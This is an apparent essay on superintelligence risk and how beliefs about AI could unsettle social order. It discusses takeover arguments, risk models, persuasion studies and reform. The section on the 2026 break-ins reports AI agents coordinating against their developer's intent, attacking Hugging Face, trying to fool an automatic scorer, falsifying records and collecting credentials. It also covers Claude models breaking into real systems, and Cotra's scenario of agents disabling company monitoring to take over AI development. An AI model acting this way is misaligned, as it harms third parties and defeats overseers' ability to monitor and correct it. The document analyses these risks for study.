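Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, but they cannot choose the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who like sweetness and invented sweeteners without calories. A superintelligence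 might likewise pursue something that merely correlated with what its trainers rewarded, and use up the land and energy that people need to live.

Those who argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity do not claim to know how. They compare it to a chess program, which a beginner can expect to lose to without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is less convincing than it seems because chess players start with equal pieces, while people would start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations and chip factories. Even a brilliant chess player usually loses with only a king and a pawn, so the outcome would depend heavily on how much control people had already handed over.

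*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides the book's thesis into four claims that must all hold, the first being that current techniques can reach superintelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares neglect today's technical constraints. The objection is fair about timing, but their argument is about what would happen once developers had overcome those constraints.

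### Whether AI would seek power

Thorstad (2026), who also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, accepts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power would help with many goals. But an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI systems will take over depends on their wanting power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

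Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis in 2021. Suppose a system can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that its top-ranked outcome requires it to keep running. Thorstad argues that such theorems do not establish a catastrophic drive, because preferring to stay switched on is very different from wanting to rule the world, and developers do not pick goals at random.

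People who expect a superintelligence to develop catastrophic drives usually think faulty training would cause them. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples often come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons.

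His test shows that the model could identify the right answer, but not that it would act on it. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, some of them had noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. The attack was far less serious than taking over the world, but it shows that a model can break a rule it recognises.

Power-seeking systems could also come to matter even if they were rare. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), systems that do not make power a priority are likely to lose influence to those that do. The same article cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found little basis for being very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none, and her conclusion still seems right.

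### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

People who disagree about takeover often disagree about different steps. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes this easier to see by dividing a fast catastrophe, one that takes a couple of weeks at most, into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, it can skip the next condition.
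3. It quickly acquires whatever knowledge it lacks.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control of something that can do catastrophic damage.
5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability.

Hendrik Luuk, of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, sees three ways the system could meet these conditions. It might gain control of dangerous equipment that already exists, do all its damage through computer networks, or invent a new physical technology. He thinks the third would be slow because it depends on physical experiments, but he accepts that a purely digital catastrophe could be fast.

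| Condition | Main doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists | LeCun: large language models will not even reach human level | Yudkowsky and Soares: current techniques could lead there |
| It has the knowledge or gets it quickly | Luuk: experiments take time | Bostrom: it could infer a great deal from little evidence |
| It quickly gains control | Narayanan and Kapoor: intelligence is not power | Yudkowsky: it could manipulate people into helping |
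| Knowledge and control suffice | Hardly anyone doubts this | |
| It quickly uses the ability | Thorstad: it need not want power that much | Yudkowsky and Soares: developers cannot choose what it wants |

Institutions can do more about control than about the other conditions. A company can require two people to approve a dangerous action separately, or make somebody turn a physical key. An AI that had persuaded one employee would still need the other's approval. Some people reply that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that gives complete access, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk concedes that if this were true, no such barrier would hold and safety would depend entirely on the AI's goals. But the AI would have to find the flaw, be in a position to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and he thinks its ability to do this depends on how people have built the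 particular network.

Luuk also used a simulation to study how much intelligence speeds up discovery. An agent chooses which hypothesis to test from a list, and a share r of the list is useful. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a useful one is therefore:

π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk uses β to measure how well an agent chooses useful hypotheses, and gives a superintelligence 0.9 and an ordinary agent 0.1. If half of all hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence has a 95 per cent chance of choosing a useful one and the ordinary agent 55 per cent, so the superintelligence finds them only about 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, it finds them about 8.3 times as fast, and with these values of β it can never be more than nine times as fast. In a digital setting, mandatory approvals at ten important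 points cut its advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. When each test took 100 times as long, as in a laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 95 times as long to finish.

The ceiling of nine comes from the value of 0.1 that Luuk gave the ordinary agent. With 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. In his model, a superintelligence also cannot think of a hypothesis missing from the list or find a quicker way to test one, although these are among the first things one would expect it to do. His point about slow experiments is more robust, but slow experiments protect people only from catastrophes that need new physical technology.

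### Multiplying the chances

The probabilities of Luuk's conditions multiply, like those of the four premises behind the claim that society must change. Here are some invented numbers, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

- There is a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligent system exists by some date.
- It has a 20 per cent chance of already knowing enough and, if it doesn't, a 25 per cent chance of learning the rest quickly. Together these make 40 per cent, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.
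- It then has a 30 per cent chance of quickly gaining control.
- Knowledge and control are certain to be enough.
- It has a 20 per cent chance of quickly using its ability to cause a catastrophe.

The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a serious estimate of this kind in 2021. His six premises run from the possibility of building powerful AI agents to the permanent loss of human power, and they allow for a slower takeover. He put the probability at about 5 per cent by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

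The method goes wrong if someone estimates each condition separately and ignores their shared causes. Suppose the 30 per cent for control and the 20 per cent for use are averages over two equally likely futures. In one, developers are careless about both security and training, and the chances are 50 and 35 per cent. In the other, developers are careful about both, and the chances are 10 and 5 per cent. The chance that both conditions hold is 17.5 per cent in the careless future and 0.5 per cent in the careful one, which averages 9 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives only 6 per cent. Accounting for this dependence raises the overall risk from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent. If every system that would misuse control also managed to get it, the risk would be 4 per cent.

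Dependence can also reduce the risk. If a frightening incident led companies to lock down their networks, the systems most likely to misuse control would have less chance of gaining it.

Even a correct product covers only one route to catastrophe, because Luuk's conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but one could also be slow or accidental. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one step reduces the risk from that path but leaves others open, and that a single weakness can affect several safeguards at once. They also insist that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Permanent loss of control requires less, since it could happen even if everyone survived.

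### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person telling them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

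The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would catch them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research, which found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also falsified some records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed to intend to deceive people, and none of this improved their scores.

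OpenAI reports that some agents in the incident stopped working on their own tasks and started to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it makes it harder to argue that AI agents will not seek such means at all. But it falls far short of the catastrophic drive that Thorstad thinks the takeover argument needs. Nor is the incident evidence that a superintelligence could take over, since no superintelligence took part and the agents never controlled anything that could have caused a catastrophe.

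Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a more alarming view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by early 2027. They could then disable the company's monitoring, recruit later and more capable models, and gradually take over AI development. If armies and governments came to depend on those models, the agents could seize physical power too.

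Cotra's figure measures how far the agents' behaviour has moved, and is not a probability. The remaining steps also differ in kind, because the agents would have to hide for months from people looking for them. Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky. But she thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had wanted to fool people instead of the scorer, and the warning might then have been much less clear.

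*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out LeCun's general answer to such scenarios. He expects AI to improve gradually, so developers can add guardrails as they go, and he expects many groups to have AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones. The July attack partly supports him. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security staff and their AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

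The attack also suggests that defenders should not rely on copies of the model they are guarding against. Hundreds of agents, most running on the same model, helped one another break the rules. Some got in each other's way, but mainly because they coordinated poorly.

The closest comparison comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and they mostly took what they found to be part of the exercise. In one incident an older model continued after recognising that its target was real,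 while in another the newest model stopped. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but it was judging its own product, and it warns against drawing conclusions from three cases.

METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

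Courts cannot usefully punish an AI agent, so enforcement has to work through the company that runs it, and someone must first identify that company. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face first reported the attack to the FBI, it did not know who or what was responsible. OpenAI came forward within days. A less scrupulous company might have kept quiet, and agents running on stolen computers might have no company behind them.

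### Mass harm by small groups

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and most of those people lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, but its attempts killed nobody. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

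AI could weaken this protection by making the skill common. If 10,000 people could build a weapon of mass destruction and one in a million of them would use it, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100, even if nobody became more violent. The calculation assumes that AI alone is enough to give people this ability, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice.

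The best evidence on practice is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks relevant to working with viruses. All of them could use the internet, and one of the two groups could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

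These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but the models may still have helped them.

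Developers have been more worried about their newer models and about more skilled users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has treated its leading models as a high biological risk since July 2025, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm. These judgements are consistent with the trial, because an expert who needs help with one difficult step may gain much more from AI than a beginner who struggles with all of them. But they rest largely on tests the developers ran or commissioned, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

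### Attack and defence

The same AI can help both attackers and defenders. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion accepts that AI could help design a deadly virus, but points out that it could also help develop a vaccine quickly, or even a single vaccine against all such threats. Which side gains more depends on what each must do to use the knowledge.

In computer security, better tools may help attackers first and defenders later, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, and that defenders repair all those they find. The number of flaws that only attackers know about is then, on average, 100 × p × (1 − p):

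| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 1 |

Raising the figure from 10 to 50 per cent nearly triples the danger, and raising it further to 99 per cent almost removes it. Defenders can also search a program for flaws before they release it. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and many organisations install repairs late or never, so a hospital that still runs ten-year-old software gets little benefit from an AI that could have fixed it.

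Biology favours attackers more, because finding a weakness in the human immune system does not repair it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. AI could speed up the design, but that would save only days, and attackers don't have to wait for safety trials. Defenders do better with measures that work against many diseases and can be prepared in advance, such as stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air.

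An attack could damage social order without threatening human survival. If people expected man-made epidemics every few years, they would avoid crowds and strangers, and many would accept almost any policing meant to stop the next one. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered how to protect a civilisation in which any small group could cause mass destruction. One of his answers was to monitor nearly everyone closely enough for the police to intervene before an attack. A government with that capacity could also prevent a strike, or arrest an opposition party's members before their first meeting.

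## How beliefs about superintelligence could disrupt society before it arrives

A widespread belief that superintelligence is coming could disrupt society before superintelligence arrives, or even if it never does. Shared beliefs, the third support of social order, are largely expectations about what other people will do, so they can weaken before anything else has changed. For example, people who expected man-made epidemics would avoid strangers even in years when nobody released a virus.

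### The social singularity

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences defines a social singularity as a break in the way society works that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. He distinguishes this from the technological singularity itself, which is a threshold in AI development such as an intelligence explosion. To count as a social singularity, the reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests and delayed permits are not enough by themselves.

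Jedlička developed the idea while criticising two scenarios. One is gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. In the other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and unemployment accumulate until society collapses. In Jedlička's reading, the many feedback loops in both scenarios only make things worse. Hardly anyone in them organises a strike or wins an election by promising to reverse course, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain a revolt.

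Jedlička's objection has some historical support. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, English farm workers destroyed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia, yet in many districts farmers were slow to bring the machines back. But those farmers still needed labourers for the harvest and had to live among them. Resistance works best while a society depends on the people who resist, so his objection weakens as gradual disempowerment progresses.

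He describes five kinds of social mechanism that could change the course of AI:

- Interpretation: people act on what they think AI is doing. When a company cuts staff, the political effect depends less on whether AI caused the cuts than on whether the public blames AI.
- Mobilisation and counter-mobilisation: people who live off the AI industry could become a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or autonomy. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over AI, activists went on hunger strike in San Francisco and London in 2025, and in January 2026 some industry insiders launched a site to help people poison AI training data.
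- Early choices that are hard to reverse: Britain settled on a railway gauge by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped to spread the same gauge in the United States. Decisions about whether to release model weights, or which values to train into early models, could last in the same way. This is a milder thing than the lock-in of a regime, since a country can still change its railways at a price.
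- Divergence between political systems: the European Union's worker protections might soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict both AI and public discussion of it. A rupture in one country need not spread to the others.
- Attachment and resistance: in one study, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered touch and warmth. People who grow attached to AI may defend it, while others may rebel against a system that seems to limit their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

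Jedlička doesn't say how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so people could disagree about whether one had happened even afterwards. He also doesn't predict who would win, and a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. His paper gives good reason to distrust any forecast of smooth change, but little help in choosing a different forecast.

### Runs on banks and on other promises

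The idea that a belief can make itself true is much older than AI. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They all try to withdraw their money and the bank fails, which makes the rumour true. The bank is fictitious, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes, but hundreds of real banks failed during the Depression.

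A depositor who doubts the rumour might still join the queue if she expects many others to withdraw their money. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1,000. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000, and if it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it gets half their value. It can pay 20 people from its cash, but to pay 60 it must sell every loan, and the other 40 people get nothing. It is therefore sensible for a depositor to leave her money in the bank if she expects only a few withdrawals, and to rush to withdraw it if she expects 60.

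A government convinced that its rival is about to build superintelligence has a reason to build it first, and the rival, seeing this, has a reason to hurry. Merton described the same spiral in countries that arm because they think war is inevitable. Beliefs about superintelligence could also disrupt state pensions. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, partly because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. If most workers came to believe that AI would end either wages or the state within twenty years, they might vote to stop paying, and pensioners would lose their income even if that AI was never built.

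A prediction can also defeat itself. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", and Jedlička thinks the technological singularity could be one, because warnings about it may persuade people to prevent it. The same belief that superintelligence is near may lead an investor to fund a laboratory and a voter to support a ban.

Bank runs are a good model for arms races and panic buying, but a poor one for the collapse of a whole legal order. A run is fast because the first people to withdraw are paid in full. Most rules don't reward people for being the first to break them, and a taxpayer who stops paying before everyone else just gets a fine. Governments have also learned to stop bank runs. The United States has insured bank deposits since 1934, and depositors who will be paid either way have little reason to care about rumours.

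### Why unrest is hard to predict

People also watch one another before they join a protest, because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

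If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in, and the riot would end with one rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, too little for any survey to detect. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a madman, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

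The general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, when 1 per cent are rioting, 2 per cent have thresholds low enough to riot, so the riot grows. In the second crowd, only 1 per cent have thresholds that low, so the riot stops growing.

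Real people don't follow thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed threshold with a probability that rises as more people join. In one of their settings, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45 per cent chance of joining. This makes a single missing person much less likely to stop a riot. They found that a little individual randomness made outcomes more predictable, because results depended more on how strongly the group wanted to act. But randomness can also start a movement in a group with no instigator, when a few people happen to act out of character. They think this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

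This makes it easier to predict whether unrest will happen than when. Suppose people are angry enough for a movement to spread once it starts, and each week there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody starts one. The chance of unrest is then about 41 per cent within a year and 93 per cent within five. An analyst who knew all this could be fairly confident that unrest would come within five years, but could not say in which year.

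Analysts also don't know the thresholds at which people would join a protest. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that people under repressive governments hide what they think, so even the opposition underestimates its support. Americans can tell a pollster without risk that they dislike AI, but their answers don't show how many neighbours would have to block a road before they joined in.

### How people have reacted so far

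American polls in autumn 2026 found widespread unease about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers another October poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57 per cent of respondents, and 65 per cent of those under 30, called AI bad for society. Yet 50 per cent of all respondents said AI was good for them personally, so at least some people must think it is good for them but bad for society.

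People mostly worry about harms they can already see or easily imagine. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a higher figure, with 73 per cent "concerned" about a potential threat to human survival. The gap probably comes partly from wording, since people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

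Chapman University's annual survey of American fears supports the same conclusion. Chapman collected the data in the spring, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, the first time that fears about AI had entered the top ten. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year. People who used AI a lot worried less, but the survey can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who worry less use it more.

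Fewer polls ask about superintelligence itself. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building it. Answers to such questions are getting harder to interpret now that the federal government calls all AI "Super Intelligence". People who oppose superintelligence don't necessarily oppose all AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

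*Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, an iDNES.cz report that draws on the Washington Post, says that about two thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, including 76 per cent of Democrats and about half of Republicans. In the last two weeks before the November elections, data centres were an important issue in the race for governor of Ohio and in Senate races in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's support for data centres. Local opponents have also stopped some projects, which makes this the clearest case of the public changing the course of AI development. But residents usually object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use, and these complaints don't depend on beliefs about superintelligence.

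Education and career choices are similarly mixed. Computer science enrolment at the University of California fell by 6 per cent in autumn 2025, after a 3 per cent fall the year before. Students may have been anticipating much better AI, but they could also see graduates already struggling to find programming jobs. A few students were clearly acting on beliefs about future AI. In 2025 *Forbes* reported that students had left Harvard and MIT to work on AI safety, including one who feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. They are too few to affect a labour market, though they may matter as instigators in Granovetter's sense.

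Financial markets react quickly to AI news, but their reactions don't suggest that investors are preparing for superintelligence. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Investors were worried about future chip sales, an ordinary business concern. Long-term interest rates are a better test of whether investors expect superintelligence, because people who expect to be either very rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save. If many investors thought this way, rates should rise. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term American bonds tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Those data predate the alarm of 2026, but they suggest that most investors had not yet changed their plans.

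Most of these reactions are therefore to current AI, or to the AI people expect in the next few years. A social singularity in Jedlička's sense would require far more people to act on the prospect of superintelligence. That could still happen quickly, because people who already oppose AI for other reasons need less persuading to join a movement against it.

### How AI could weaken common knowledge

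The common knowledge that Weyl wants to protect lets people act together. In Granovetter's second crowd, the 99 onlookers don't riot because none of them can see how many others are nearly ready. If they had all said publicly beforehand how ready they were, two friends could have agreed to join together, and nearly everyone else would have followed. Law-abiding people depend on the same kind of knowledge, since they pay their taxes more willingly when they can see that others pay.

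AI can damage this knowledge without persuading anyone of anything false. When a whole country watched the same evening news, each viewer knew roughly what the others had seen. A chatbot answers each person privately, so two neighbours who ask about the same election may hear different things without finding out. Software that writes thousands of comments in different voices makes it hard to tell how many real people hold a view, so people may join a movement with few real supporters or stay out of one with many. Once anybody can make a convincing video, a politician filmed taking a bribe can say the film is fake.

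### What the persuasion experiments found

AI could also change the beliefs themselves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of their June study. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The shifts below are relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

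| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

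AI seems to out-persuade human debaters by saying more. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly couldn't tell when a partner was giving them false information, so a persuader loses little by being careless about accuracy.

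When the team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on opinions, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These numbers are not a forecast for a whole society, because the participants were paid to read and reply, whereas most people ignore political messages. If a campaign drew 2 per cent of voters into such a conversation, the average lasting effect across all voters would be about 0.04 points on the 100-point scale. Opponents could use AI too, and the experiments didn't test what happens when someone hears both sides. They also didn't cover conversations between friends, or measure whether people would accept an election result or obey a court.

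The worrying case is a company that trains its chatbot to favour one side. A campaign has to seek out voters, but hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week. The company could therefore reach a large share of a country at once, and its rivals could not reply inside those conversations. Nobody yet knows whether the small lasting effects would add up over many conversations.

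### Whether AI could improve public reasoning

The same abilities could help people reason better. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that gives people many facts could leave them better informed, if the facts are true. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Costello and others have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what its operators tell it to do.

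Tools for group discussion are more promising for building common knowledge, because they show people what others think. Polis, the remedy Weyl suggests, is one of them. A team at Google DeepMind went further in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, members criticised it, and the AI revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion.

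That is decent evidence that AI can help willing strangers find common ground, but a preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the system did not check whether what people wrote was true. Real disputes also include people who would rather win than agree, and they may not trust a mediator owned by a technology company. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build and test such tools now, so that they are widely used before an intelligence explosion begins. Starting early makes sense because people will probably take longer to trust these tools than developers will take to build them. Citizens who had seen a tool fairly handle a dispute over a bus route would have some reason to rely on it in a dispute over who should control a superintelligence.

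## What changes are proposed, and whether they would preserve order

Agreement among citizens achieves little unless they have a way to change the rules. Edmund Burke, the Irish politician whom many conservatives regard as their founder, thought a state with no way to change could not preserve itself. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he pointed to England in 1688, when Parliament kept the monarchy and the courts but replaced a king who had threatened the country's laws and church. Burke wanted people to repair the part that had failed and leave the rest alone, and he attacked the French revolutionaries for pulling everything down at once.

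### Why elites shared the vote

Burke gave prudent rulers a reason to reform. In "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a reason why selfish rulers would reform too. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt only in unusual years, such as during a slump. The elite could offer the poor money in those years, but the poor know the payments would stop once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes a promise of continued payments believable, because they can then tax the rich in quiet years too.

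Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 40. A revolution would permanently destroy 40 and leave the workers with the other 60, so the elite has to offer them at least 20 a year more on average. If it pays only when workers could revolt, it can buy them off when:

q × T ≥ R − w

Here q is the share of years in which workers could revolt, T is what the elite pays them in each of those years, R is their yearly income after a revolution, and w is their income now. If workers could revolt in one year out of ten, paying them the elite's entire income of 60 in that year would average only 6 a year. That is too little to prevent a revolution, so the elite has to share power. If they could revolt every other year, payments of 40 would average 20 a year, which is enough for the elite to keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, with its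 strong socialist movement, got a welfare state decades before it got full democracy.

There is some evidence that unrest leads rulers to share power. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies with more Swing Riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before the Reform Act widened the vote. But unrest can also frighten rulers into giving less. In Russia, districts with more peasant unrest before 1864 got less peasant representation in the new local assemblies. Reform can fail to calm people, too. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote of pre-revolutionary France that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to reform, because people stop tolerating a grievance once they see that it can end. Mikhail Gorbachev set out to save the Soviet Union by reforming it, and it broke up within seven years.

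The model depends on the threat of revolt, which Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to weaken. If AI cut the chance of a successful revolt to 10 per cent, and failed rebels got nothing, revolting would be worth 6 a year on average, so workers who earn 40 would not revolt. If AI also cut their income to 10, they would be far more desperate but would still lose by revolting. The elite would have no selfish reason to offer them anything. On this reasoning, reform has to come while workers can still withhold something, and it has to be hard to undo.

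### Sharing the gains

OpenAI set out the new social contract that Altman has called for in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it published in April as a starting point for discussion. It compares the task with the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments responded to industrialisation with labour protections and social insurance. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes the main economic proposals:

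- A public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves the financing to policymakers and companies.
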